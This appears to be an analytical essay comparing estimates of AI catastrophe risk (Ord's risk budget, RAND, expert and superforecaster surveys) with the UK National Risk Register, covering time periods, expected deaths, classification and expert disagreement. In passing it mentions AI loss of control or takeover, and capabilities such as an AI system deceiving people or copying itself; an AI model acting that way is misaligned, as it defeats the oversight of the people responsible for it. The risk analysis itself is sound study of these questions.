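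If RAND's analysts would have left the probability blank whether the true chance was 0.1% or 10%, because the evidence was too thin either way, then the blank isn't evidence either that the danger is small or, as some people who cite "deep uncertainty" claim, that it is large. A reader who thought the chance was 2% before opening the assessment should still think so afterwards.

The missing estimate is a reason to doubt confident claims about the probability. Anyone who is sure that it is below one in a million, or above one half, is claiming to know something that a team of professional risk analysts could not find in the literature available in 2024. They might have a good argument, but they need to present it.

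A published figure should be read with the same care. The Lancet and RAND reviews had much the same evidence about AI, even though the Lancet's 0.4% looks more scientific than RAND's lack of a figure. The Lancet's commissioners were willing to report what forecasters believed, while RAND's analysts, at least in their main findings, were not.

Willis and colleagues, writing for RAND, advise governments to develop plans for hazards once the assessments have adequate evidence behind them, which would make AI among the last hazards to get a plan. But they also advise governments to adapt their planning to uncertainties that research can't resolve. For AI, the second recommendation is more useful, because the clearest evidence about a global AI catastrophe would come only when one happened.

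## Longtermist risk budgets and how they would score on a register

RAND's analysts gave no probability for an AI catastrophe, but Toby Ord gave a personal estimate of 1 in 10 per century in *The Precipice*. That sounds far more alarming than anything in the UK's National Risk Register, in large part because it covers a century and the register covers five years. Over five years, Ord's estimate comes to about half a percent, which would put AI in the register's second-lowest likelihood band. If the catastrophe killed everyone, though, AI would still account for more expected British deaths than the register's pandemic.

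### How Ord reached his figures

A risk budget assigns a probability to each possible cause of a chosen outcome over a chosen period. Besides the 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, Ord gives 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war and climate change. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview about the book, lists natural pandemics at only 1 in 10,000. These five figures add up to about 13.5%. Ord's total is 1 in 6, or 16.7%, because he also allows for other causes, including ones that nobody has foreseen. AI makes up 60% of his total.

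The grounds for these estimates vary widely by cause. For natural dangers, Ord relies on how long humanity has survived. If in each century natural causes had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity, it would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 centuries (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). At 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 74%, which fits the record much better.

AI has no such record, so Ord splits the question in two. He told Wiblin and colleagues that there is about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and about a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity does not stay in charge of its own future. Multiplying the two gives 10%. Both numbers are judgements, but a reader can change one and keep the other. Someone who thinks such AI is 90% likely this century, and accepts the 20%, gets 18%.

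Ord's nuclear figure is low for a different reason. He knew of no scientific pathway by which an all-out war with current arsenals would kill everyone, and no solid account of how it could permanently end civilisation. The UK register gives a limited nuclear war between other states a 1–5% chance within five years, which is 18–64% over a century at a constant rate. Ord could accept that range and keep his estimate of 1 in 1,000, because he thinks humanity would almost certainly recover.

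His main worry about engineered pandemics is research that makes existing pathogens deadlier or more contagious, since pathogens have escaped from laboratories more often than people realise. He also expects more people to become able to make a dangerous virus as biotechnology gets cheaper and easier, which raises the chance that one of them will be among the very few who want to cause a catastrophe. He treats AI that helps someone build a virus as part of the pandemic risk, so the 1 in 10 for AI leaves out part of AI's contribution.

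### What Ord changed in 2024

In February 2024 Ord reassessed four of the risks. He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, and he saw no clear overall direction for pandemics or AI. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of 10, and none of the risks had changed by that much.

The estimated climate risk fell partly because emissions were no longer following the worst path that scientists had modelled, and partly because scientists had narrowed their estimates of how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide. Ord notes that cutting emissions made the world safer, while the better estimates showed that it had been somewhat safer all along. A risk budget can therefore change because estimates improve, even if the danger stays the same.

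Ord raised his estimate of nuclear risk after Russia invaded Ukraine. He also expected arsenals to grow, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads was due to expire in February 2026. Larger arsenals would weaken his main reason for the low estimate. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also left the field.

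He was impressed that scientists had several Covid vaccines ready within a year, when the previous record for any vaccine was ten years. But he was disappointed by how little governments spent on preparing for the next pandemic. He also noted that risky research went on much as before, and that language models might help inexperienced people make a biological weapon.

His reasoning about AI has dated the most. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that were trained to win and had no information about human values. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong. He thought the problem had shifted from giving AI enough information about ethics to making it care about ethics. He was also somewhat reassured that language models are not agents unless people build agents out of them. People have since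 done that on a large scale, and such agents caused the incidents of summer 2026. His other two considerations were fiercer competition between companies, which pointed to more risk, and new attention from governments, which pointed to less.

### A century's risk in five years

Converting a budget into the register's terms requires assuming that the risk is the same every year. A 10% chance of catastrophe over 100 years leaves a 90% chance of avoiding one. The chance of avoiding one over any five of those years is then 0.9⁰·⁰⁵, or 99.47%, which leaves a 0.53% chance of catastrophe. Over two years, the period that officials use for attacks, the chance of catastrophe is 0.21%. Both figures fall in the register's 0.2–1% band, though 0.21% is barely above the lower limit.

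| Cause | Ord's figure for a century | Chance in five years | UK likelihood band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 0.53% | 0.2–1% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.17% | Below 0.2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | Below 0.2% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | Below 0.2% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0005% | Below 0.2% |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | 0.91% | 0.2–1% |

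Even Ord's total risk estimate would fall in the second-lowest band. The lowest band has no lower limit, so engineered and natural pandemics would both fall in it, although Ord thinks engineered ones are more than 300 times as likely.

Ord's own reasoning suggests that a constant rate fits AI poorly. If the danger comes from something more intelligent than humanity, the risk is small before anyone builds it and perhaps large soon afterwards. If half of the century's risk falls in the next ten years, the ten-year chance is 5% and the five-year chance is 1 − 0.95⁰·⁵, or about 2.5%, which is one band higher than a constant rate gives. AI would reach the pandemic's band of 5–25% only if at least half of the century's risk fell in the next five years. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate for the century but expects less than a fiftieth of that risk in the next five years would put AI in the bottom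 band.

A risk's position on the grid also depends on which scenario officials choose. They leave out highly unlikely extremes when they write a reasonable worst case, and they might well treat the end of humanity as one. They would then choose something milder, such as an AI system that disables hospitals and kills 2,000 people. Disasters that kill at least 2,000 people include all those that kill everyone, so they must be at least as likely, and probably much more likely. Yet the milder scenario would get the same top score for deaths. An official entry for AI could therefore sit further to the right on the grid than Ord's figure would, even if nobody at the Cabinet Office agreed with his estimate.

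Baum (2020) makes a similar point about the whole field in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, arguing that a catastrophe's probability can't be stated properly without specifying how severe it has to be. A figure for "an AI disaster" means very little without a severity threshold.

### Expected deaths in the UK

Expected deaths are the chance of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The pandemic scenario is a good comparison because officials have published its numbers. The Cabinet Office assumes that 4% of the people who fall ill need hospital care and 2.5% die. In the 2025 edition of the register, according to a later UK government strategy, half the population falls ill, 1.34 million people go to hospital and 840,000 die. Those figures imply a population of about 67 million. In its 2026 guide, the UK government again assumed that half the population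 would fall ill.

If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, the British toll would be all 67 million.

| Scenario | Chance in five years | UK deaths if it happens | Expected UK deaths | Impact score for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, bottom of its band | 5% | 840,000 | 42,000 | 5 |
| Pandemic, top of its band | 25% | 840,000 | 210,000 | 5 |
| AI, constant rate | 0.53% | 67 million | About 350,000 | 5 |
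| AI, half the risk in the next ten years | 2.5% | 67 million | About 1.7 million | 5 |

On Ord's figure, AI accounts for roughly eight times as many expected deaths as the pandemic at 5%, and about 1.7 times as many as the pandemic at 25%. But AI would look like the smaller problem on the grid, because both risks would sit in the top row and the pandemic would be two columns closer to the dangerous corner.

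The grid is misleading here because its impact scale stops too early. In the UK government's scoring, anything above 1,000 deaths gets a 5, and each step below that covers about five times as many deaths as the one before. If the steps continued this way, 5 would end at 5,000 deaths and 6 at 25,000. The pandemic would score 9, and the death of everyone in the country would score 11.

The comparison counts only people alive today. For an average person in the UK, Ord's 1 in 10 figure implies about a 1 in 190 chance of dying in an AI catastrophe within five years, while the pandemic scenario implies a chance of between about 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 320. Someone who accepts Ord's figure therefore has a selfish reason to take the risk seriously, even if they care only about the next five years. A longtermist would also count the loss of all future generations, which would make the gap vastly bigger.

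Several assumptions raise AI's score, the biggest being that everyone dies. Ord's 10% also includes futures in which people survive but machines are in control. If those futures make up half of his 10% and nobody dies in them, the expected deaths fall to about 175,000, which is below the top of the pandemic range. A count of deaths would leave out the harm in those futures, which would still be enormous.

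The pandemic figure in this comparison may also be too low. GB News reported in June 2026 that the UK Health Security Agency puts the chance of a pandemic higher than the register does (*Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*). The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) describes the agency's method, which is similar to the register's and also covers five years. If the true chance were above about 42%, and the scenario still meant 840,000 deaths, the pandemic would rank above AI on the constant-rate figure.

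However, the figure of 840,000 deaths assumes that nobody does anything to slow the disease. The pandemic figure also excludes outbreaks of other sizes, and the AI figure excludes any AI disaster that humanity would recover from.

### How far the result depends on Ord

The answer changes a lot depending on whose estimate is used. The table applies the method used for Ord's estimate to those of Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and the forecasters whose figures the Lancet commissioners used. It assumes that the rate of risk is constant over the period each estimate covers and that everyone in the UK would die.

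| Who made the estimate | Estimate | Chance in five years | UK likelihood band | Expected UK deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.4% by 2100 | 0.03% | Below 0.2% | About 17,000 |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 3% by 2100 | Just under 0.2% | Below 0.2% | About 130,000 |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% in 100 years | 0.53% | 0.2–1% | About 350,000 |
| Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% in ten years | More than 5% | 5–25% or higher | More than 3.4 million |

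The superforecasters would put AI well below even the lowest likelihood for the pandemic. Hubinger would put it far above the pandemic and in at least the same likelihood band. Their estimates for the next five years differ by a factor of about 200, although the written figures look close (3% and 10%) or identical (10% and 10%).

The same comparison gives the probability at which an AI catastrophe would match the pandemic. If everyone dies and the rate is constant, AI matches the pandemic's 42,000 expected deaths at about 1.2% per century, and its 210,000 at about 6%. By this measure, anyone whose estimate is above 6% should rank AI first, and anyone below 1.2% should rank the pandemic first. Between the two, the ranking depends on where the pandemic lies in its band. An official who finds Ord's 1 in 10 far too high could halve it and still be near the top of that middle range.

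### Choices that reorder a register

Ranking by expected deaths is itself a choice. Boyd and Wilson showed in 2023, in the journal *Risk Analysis*, how much such choices matter. They invented six risks, labelled A to F, with different probabilities and death tolls, and ranked them repeatedly while changing the assumptions:

- the scenario, which was either challenging or the worst case
- the period, which was one year or fifty
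- the discount rate, which was 0% or 3%
- the decision rule, which turns the estimates into a priority order

A discount rate makes later harms count for less. At 3% a year, a death in fifty years counts for about 23% of a death today. Discounting hardly matters over the register's five years, but over a century it can remove most of the weight given to a danger that arrives late.

The order of the six risks changed in seven of the eight analyses, which shows that an official can alter the ranking without learning anything new about the hazards. Because Boyd and Wilson made up the risks to illustrate the problem, the analyses don't show how often a real register would change. Boyd and Wilson complain that users of these assessments often can't see which assumptions officials made, and that the public has never had a chance to approve those assumptions.

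They also plotted the six risks by likelihood and impact. Three were close together in what would be the high-priority corner of a coloured grid, although one of them had twenty times the expected deaths of another.

Boyd and Wilson looked at the national risk assessments of five countries and found few or no global catastrophes in each. Norwegian officials, for example, mentioned in a single sentence that a large volcanic eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees, but did not discuss how that would affect the rest of the world. In a separate 2023 report, Kevin Kohler reached the same conclusion from nine assessments.

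Boyd and Wilson used simple estimates to calculate that several existential risks each have a higher expected toll than all the usual natural hazards combined, even over a single year and counting only people alive today. They concluded that governments don't need longtermism to justify working on these risks, and that longtermism may even make it harder to get them onto the agenda. The British figures above support Boyd and Wilson if the probability is as high as Ord's estimate, but not if it is as low as the superforecasters'.

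Period alone can move AI across a boundary. According to their summary of Kohler's report, the European Commission recommends looking ahead at least 25 to 35 years, and including any risk, however rare, that could cost more than 0.6% of national income. Over 25 years, Ord's constant rate gives AI a chance of 2.6%, and over 35 years 3.6%. Both are in the UK's 1–5% band, one higher than before. (Other risks would rise as well, so AI might not overtake any of them.)

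Other countries' risk assessments also have a low ceiling on impact. Kohler found that Covid had already exceeded the worst pandemic scenario in most national assessments. Only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top impact categories that roughly matched Covid's impact, and even there, a much worse event would fall in the same category as Covid.

Boyd and Wilson answer the objection that the probabilities are too uncertain to publish by noting that officials already publish very uncertain ones. In 2015, Swiss analysts put the yearly chance of a solar storm of a certain size at 1 in 80. In 2020, after a new mathematical analysis, they put it at 1 in 1,700, and later evidence from tree rings suggested that such storms might be more common after all. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands precision, but the Swiss could at least look for better evidence about past storms, which nobody can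 do for AI catastrophes.

Boyd and Wilson would replace the grid with a list ordered by expected harm, using a publicly agreed scenario, period and discount rate. This would solve the impact ceiling problem, but it would also make the ranking depend much more directly on the probabilities, which are the weakest part of the estimates for AI.

### How good the probabilities are

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. It rates ten methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use for a small research group, and usefulness of results, and describes these ratings as informal. Five of the ten methods are most relevant here.

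| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Average of an opinion survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Simple models based on past events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |

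Ord's budget belongs mostly in the first row, which covers opinion without direct reference to a model or data. Forty-five percent of the sources relied at least partly on such opinion, including every source on AI.

Beard and colleagues see some value in expert opinion, which scientists in many fields use when data are missing. But they complain that people who estimate existential risks rarely take the precautions that would make their opinions more reliable. For instance, a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but hardly any of the people who published estimates mentioned having had it. Beard and colleagues also warn that overconfidence becomes a bigger problem when someone's name is attached to a figure, as Ord's is to his estimates. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA raises the related worry that readers may anchor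 too strongly on Ord's numbers.

Calculations can be just as unreliable. One simple model estimates the chance that research on modified flu viruses starts a pandemic by multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that safety measures then fail to contain it. Beard and colleagues report that two groups of scientists used this model and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million. The disagreements about AI are smaller than that.

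A record of past events can mislead as well, even for natural hazards. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is about a 67% chance that none hits in a century (0.996¹⁰⁰), so an analyst with only a century of data would probably underestimate the risk. Counting near misses would help. A record of human survival has a further problem, because nobody would be here to study it if humanity had died out.

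*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* extends the objection by arguing that an insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, but no comparable set of past cases exists for AI catastrophe. The objection applies to the thresholds of 1.2% and 6% as much as to Ord's 10%, because someone with no basis for estimating the probability also has no basis for saying that it is above 6%, or that it is too small to matter.

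Better methods would help somewhat. Beard and colleagues recommend structured discussion for AI in particular. In the Delphi technique, for example, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons and answer again, often over several rounds. Superforecasters had not tried to predict human extinction when Beard and colleagues wrote. They did so in the 2022 tournament, though its two groups still disagreed widely about AI. Superforecasters also become much less accurate when they look more than a year ahead. Prediction markets, in which people bet on an outcome, are hard to use for extinction because nobody could collect the winnings.

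Baum replied that high-quality analysis would need large investments. Beard, Rowe and Fox answered in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020). They accepted that rigorous methods tend to be harder to use, but insisted that researchers could easily improve both rigour and ease of use. They also raised concerns about the term "existential catastrophe", which can express a value judgement as well as describe an event. This matters for Ord's figure because people who disagree about whether a comfortable life under the permanent control of machines would be a catastrophe should give different probabilities, even if they expect the same future.

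They praise the IPCC for stating how likely something is and, separately, how confident it is in that judgement, a practice that would suit a register well. The UK government does something similar, giving each score a confidence rating based on the evidence, the assumptions and outside factors. It could give AI a score and mark it as low confidence. If Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 is right only to within an order of magnitude, meaning anywhere from 3% to 30% a century, the five-year chance runs from about 0.15% to 1.8%. The entry would then span three likelihood bands, as many as officials already allow for digital resilience failure.

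## Why institutions with different purposes and experts rank AI differently

Differences in time period and unit explain much, but not all, of the gap between the UK's National Risk Register and Toby Ord's risk budget. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes close to removing both differences. It surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 on the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, the same period the register uses for accidents and natural hazards. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

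The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance, assuming no new safeguards. "Dangerous capabilities", such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or copy itself, got the highest estimate, at 21.5%. British officials put a pandemic in the 5–25% band, which also covers that estimate, but they have no entry for AI.

The 21.5% covers a large financial loss or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy, as well as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equally severe, and that an expert may have had only one kind of harm in mind. Even so, converting units won't put AI on the register. The remaining explanations concern where officials file AI's harms, what each document is for, what evidence its writers accept, who the writers are and what they value.

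### Filing AI's harms under other headings

If a terrorist group used an AI system to design a virus and then released it, the World Economic Forum could list the event under any of four entries. "Infectious diseases" includes man-made pathogens, the weapons entry includes deliberate biological releases, armed conflict includes terrorism, and AI has its own entry. Ord and the Lancet commissioners also put such a virus under different headings.

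Overlap between risk categories is one of the Forum's explanations for AI's 30th place in its two-year ranking. AI specialists also have trouble separating these categories. Saeri and colleagues list dangerous capabilities separately from weapons and cyberattacks, but say that an AI system that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

Spreading AI's harms across other entries can hide a large total. Suppose AI raises the five-year chance of each of six emergencies from 10% to 12%. All six stay in the 5–25% band, so the grid looks the same. But the expected number of emergencies rises from 0.60 to 0.72, the same increase as from adding a new entry with a 12% likelihood.

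A minister deciding how strictly to regulate AI developers needs this total, because one rule might reduce all six dangers. The total makes no difference to a hospital's emergency plans.

Classification explains much less about how institutions rank loss of control, the danger behind Ord's 1 in 10 estimate. Loss of control involves no human attacker, so officials can't classify it as terrorism or crime, and no other entry on the public grid clearly covers it.

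Classifying AI as a chronic risk also makes the UK government slower to revise its assessment. Officials can update their assessment of an acute risk whenever the evidence changes. The government describes its analysis of chronic risks as a snapshot, and has promised a new one only before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

### Responding to a disaster or preventing it

Dan Jarvis told Parliament in February 2026 that the UK government reviews the register to keep the scenarios that best inform emergency preparedness, according to Parallel Parliament. In its 2026 guide, for example, the government advises businesses to plan for long staff absences in a pandemic and to make sure that critical sites have working generators in case of a power cut, but it is hard to think of similar advice about human extinction.

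Someone who uses a risk budget to choose a career or a cause may have decades, and can work on prevention instead of response.

This difference can reverse a ranking even if everyone accepts the same numbers. At the bottom of its likelihood band, the register's pandemic accounts for 42,000 expected British deaths. Ord's estimate for AI implies about 350,000, assuming the catastrophe kills everyone. Suppose a stockpile of medicines would halve the deaths in a pandemic, saving 21,000 lives on average. No stockpile would help after an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, so an emergency planner should put the pandemic first. Now suppose a research programme costing the same would cut the chance of the AI catastrophe by a tenth, saving 35,000 lives on average. A donor who could pay for either should then put AI first.

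There is a good argument for limiting a register to dangers that its readers can do something about. Every entry takes up the time of local officials and businesses, who may start to ignore a register full of dangers they can't plan for. The counterargument is that a list built around response tends to omit the dangers for which response is useless, and prevention matters most for those.

But British officials do list a nuclear war between other states, which they can't prevent, because they can prepare for its effects at home. They could do the same for an AI disaster that most people would survive. By October 2026 the government was working on a response to incidents involving AI agents, so it evidently thinks some response is possible. Purpose also can't explain why the Forum's respondents and Ord rank AI differently, since neither was writing emergency plans.

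### Precedent and judgement

Officials have to defend their scores to people who may disagree, and a past event is the easiest evidence to cite. They base the digital failure entry on the 2024 outage, and justify the new entry on cyber attacks against water systems by citing reported attacks on the sector. Similarly, Clinical Services Journal's *UKHSA publishes first Health Security Risk Assessment in boost to pandemic preparedness* reports that health officials consider respiratory infections the greatest risk to the country's health security, and lists "repeated historical precedence" among the reasons.

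In practice the rule is fairly loose. The pathogen in the register's pandemic scenario is unknown, but pandemics have happened many times, so officials can treat the scenario as a new case of a familiar risk. The Dutch experts went further by scoring the breakup of NATO, which has never happened.

The argument for requiring precedents is that people can imagine any number of catastrophes, and without some test of evidence, a register would favour whichever danger had the most persuasive advocates. Officials who disagree about floods can check the flood records, but they may have no evidence to consult if they disagree about an AI takeover.

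The case for accepting judgement starts from the way disasters vary in size. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, point out that catastrophes tend to be rare and that the worst can be extreme outliers. A record of ordinary disasters may then leave out most of the danger. Take an invented hazard for which events ten times as deadly are only four times as rare:

| Deaths per event | Events per century | Expected deaths per century |
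|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 25,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.625 | 62,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.156 | 156,250 |

The largest events account for more than 60% of the expected deaths, even though there is about an 86% chance that a century passes without one.

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University who has advised the White House on environmental policy, made a related argument in a lecture that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* summarises. Societies often learn to manage a danger by suffering from it and then changing how they act, but they can't do this with a catastrophe that leaves nobody to learn from it. Wiener thinks this inability to learn, more than uncertainty, is the best reason to take precautions early.

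He also warns that precautions need careful analysis, because a measure against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another. Strict limits on AI might slow research on vaccines, for example. His argument supports acting without a precedent, but an official could accept it and still not know whether AI's chance of causing a catastrophe is 10% or 0.1%.

If officials left AI out because they had no events to study, the AI agent incidents of summer 2026 should make an entry more likely. If later updates still leave it out, purpose or classification will look like a better explanation than a lack of precedent.

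### Who does the judging

The four groups behind these documents also came to their roles in different ways, which could affect their views on AI. The last column of the table is a guess at that effect, because nobody has asked all four groups the same question.

| Judges | How they came to be judges | Probable effect on AI's place |
|---|---|---|
| The Forum's respondents | They belong to its network | Few know AI well, so familiar political and environmental risks may do better |
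| The Bulletin's board | The Bulletin looks for specialists in nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies | AI appears mostly through its effects on older dangers |
| British officials | Their department is responsible for the risk | A danger without an obvious department is easy to miss |
| Longtermist researchers | They chose to study threats to humanity's future | Estimates of those threats are likely to be high |

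The UK government says outside panels help it avoid groupthink, and they do offer some protection. The Forum and the Bulletin also draw on several professions, but people who dismiss the Doomsday Clock are unlikely to help set it.

Self-selection could have a large effect on longtermist estimates. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who have thought about AI, 100 put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and 900 put it at 0.1%, an average of about 1.1%. Half of the worried people decide to work on the problem, along with 1% of the rest. The new field has 50 worried members and nine from the less worried group. Its average estimate is about 8.5%, even though nobody has changed their mind or reasoned badly.

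The same problem probably affects the 272 experts, since people who volunteer for three rounds of questions about AI risk may well be more worried than people who decline. But a worried group can still be right. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who know least about them are the least concerned. A survey taken at one time can't show whether the arguments convince people who study them or whether people who are already worried are more likely to study them.

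AI experts also disagree about the risk. The same survey cites the prominent researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. If the Cabinet Office appointed an AI expert to a panel, the choice of expert could matter more than anything else in the process.

Profession seems to make much less difference within the World Economic Forum's survey. The Forum reports that respondents from business, government, universities and other groups generally agreed about the most severe risks over the next two years. This is some evidence that officials don't judge risks differently from everyone else, but only 124 officials took part, and they answered as individuals.

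### Future people, borders and large numbers

Counting future generations changes how bad extinction would be but not how likely it is, so someone who cared only about people alive today could accept Ord's probabilities unchanged. Longtermism explains why his table covers existential catastrophes rather than smaller disasters such as floods.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) also suggests that people disagree about AI mainly because they have different beliefs about what causes what and what will happen, and much less because they have different values. It analyses what leading optimists and pessimists said about extinction, jobs and human relationships on Lex Fridman's podcast. The finding may not apply to civil servants, and the arguments people make in public may not be the ones that persuaded them in private.

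A national risk register can give a global catastrophe its top score even though it focuses on one country. British officials mostly count harm inside the UK, which has about 0.8% of the world's population. A catastrophe that killed 100 million people, spread evenly around the world, would kill about 840,000 in the UK, as many as the register's pandemic scenario. But the register will underrate a disaster that mainly kills people elsewhere, as it does with a distant nuclear war.

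Psychologists offer a different explanation, that people neglect very large disasters without meaning to. Paul Slovic has studied this for decades, and his later article with Herbert Lin applied the idea to nuclear war. *Compassion Fade* describes an earlier result, in which people valued saving a life less when it was part of a larger tragedy, and links it to a general tendency to notice each additional unit less than the last.

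A British experiment shows how strong the effect can be. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 people to imagine being a government minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of 12 projects to prevent deaths from flooding. They gave an average of £13,175 to save one person in the UK. To save five, they gave £2,972 per life, or just under £15,000 in total. To save a group of more than 10,000, they gave about £7 per life.

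The spending limit partly explains the £7, because £13,175 for each of 10,812 people would have cost more than £140 million. It doesn't explain why participants valued five lives barely more than one, since very few reached the limit in that comparison. Participants also gave somewhat less to projects abroad. When the same people read headlines in a brain scanner, their responses to possible financial losses grew with the amount at stake, but their responses to British lives at risk shrank as the number rose.

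Other results are less clear. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports no difference between charity appeals about one victim and appeals about many. *The Risks We Dread* deals with threats to people's own community, which is closer to the case of AI. It reports that fear grows between 10 deaths and 100, then stays about the same at 1,000. It suggests that this pattern has a different cause from the numbing that Slovic studies, because losing their community also threatens people's own survival.

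Insensitivity to large numbers is a poor explanation for AI's lower ranking in particular. A pandemic or a nuclear war would also kill huge numbers of people, and the pandemic gets the register's top impact score. This insensitivity should make it harder to tell one enormous disaster from another, and might make people more comfortable with a scale that stops at 1,000 deaths, but it should not push AI below the others.

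Wiener's explanation fits AI better. He argues that people judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall examples, and they can't recall any of a disaster that has never happened. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) makes much the same point about emotional memories. Wiener adds that although the public often worries more than experts about dangers it has experienced, the lack of examples leaves it less worried than experts about rare global catastrophes.

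A sceptic can use the same psychology to argue that people may overestimate the risk of an AI takeover, because decades of films about hostile machines have made one easy to picture. A bias can explain why someone's estimate might be wrong, but showing that it is wrong takes other evidence.

### Which explanations leave a real disagreement

The Forum's survey allows a fairly clean test of one cause, the time period. The same people rated the same 33 risks with the same definitions for two years and for ten, and AI rose from 30th to 5th. The judges didn't change and neither did the list, so those can't explain the jump alone. (Classification may still contribute, if people file today's AI harms under misinformation and save the AI entry for future ones.)

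AI rose in the ranking because respondents expected it to do more harm over the longer period, not because they expected other risks to ease. They expected only geoeconomic confrontation to become less severe, and its ten-year average of 4.57 was still well above AI's two-year average of 3.50. If AI's own score had stayed the same, it would not have gained a place. Respondents' ratings for AI also rose by more than their ratings for most other risks.

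But the time period covered can't explain why AI ranks higher for 2026 alone, a ranking that came from a different question. Only some of the other explanations would let one person consistently accept both of the documents that seem to conflict.

| Explanation | Example | Could one person accept both? |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 30th over two years and 5th over ten | Yes |
| Classification | An AI-designed virus under "AI" or under "biological attack" | Yes |
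| Purpose | No entry in a register and first place in a risk budget | Yes |
| Standards of evidence | No score and a personal estimate of 1 in 10 | Yes if the blank means "we don't know", no if it means "negligible" |
| Judges | Two groups' figures for the same event and period | No, if the figures are far apart |
| Values | Counting future generations or only people alive now | Yes |
| Psychology | An unfamiliar danger seems less likely than it is | No, because someone has the probability wrong |

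British officials have published no probability for an AI catastrophe, so the register doesn't show whether they disagree with Ord. An official who accepts his estimate of 1 in 10 and one who thinks it absurd could both have approved the same grid. The clearest evidence of real disagreement comes from people who answered the same question.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. All of the worried participants were specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%.

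Both groups were estimating a probability, not how much a catastrophe would matter, and they did so for the same period and purpose. The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap isn't typical of experts in general. But the gap remained after a long exchange of arguments, and *Why They Disagree* describes the result as "little convergence". It attributes such disputes mostly to different causal models, forecasts and ideas about intelligence and control.

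Some of this disagreement is about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. These sceptics and the worried group may partly agree about where AI could lead but disagree about how soon. A planner who looks only five years ahead would still get very different advice from each.
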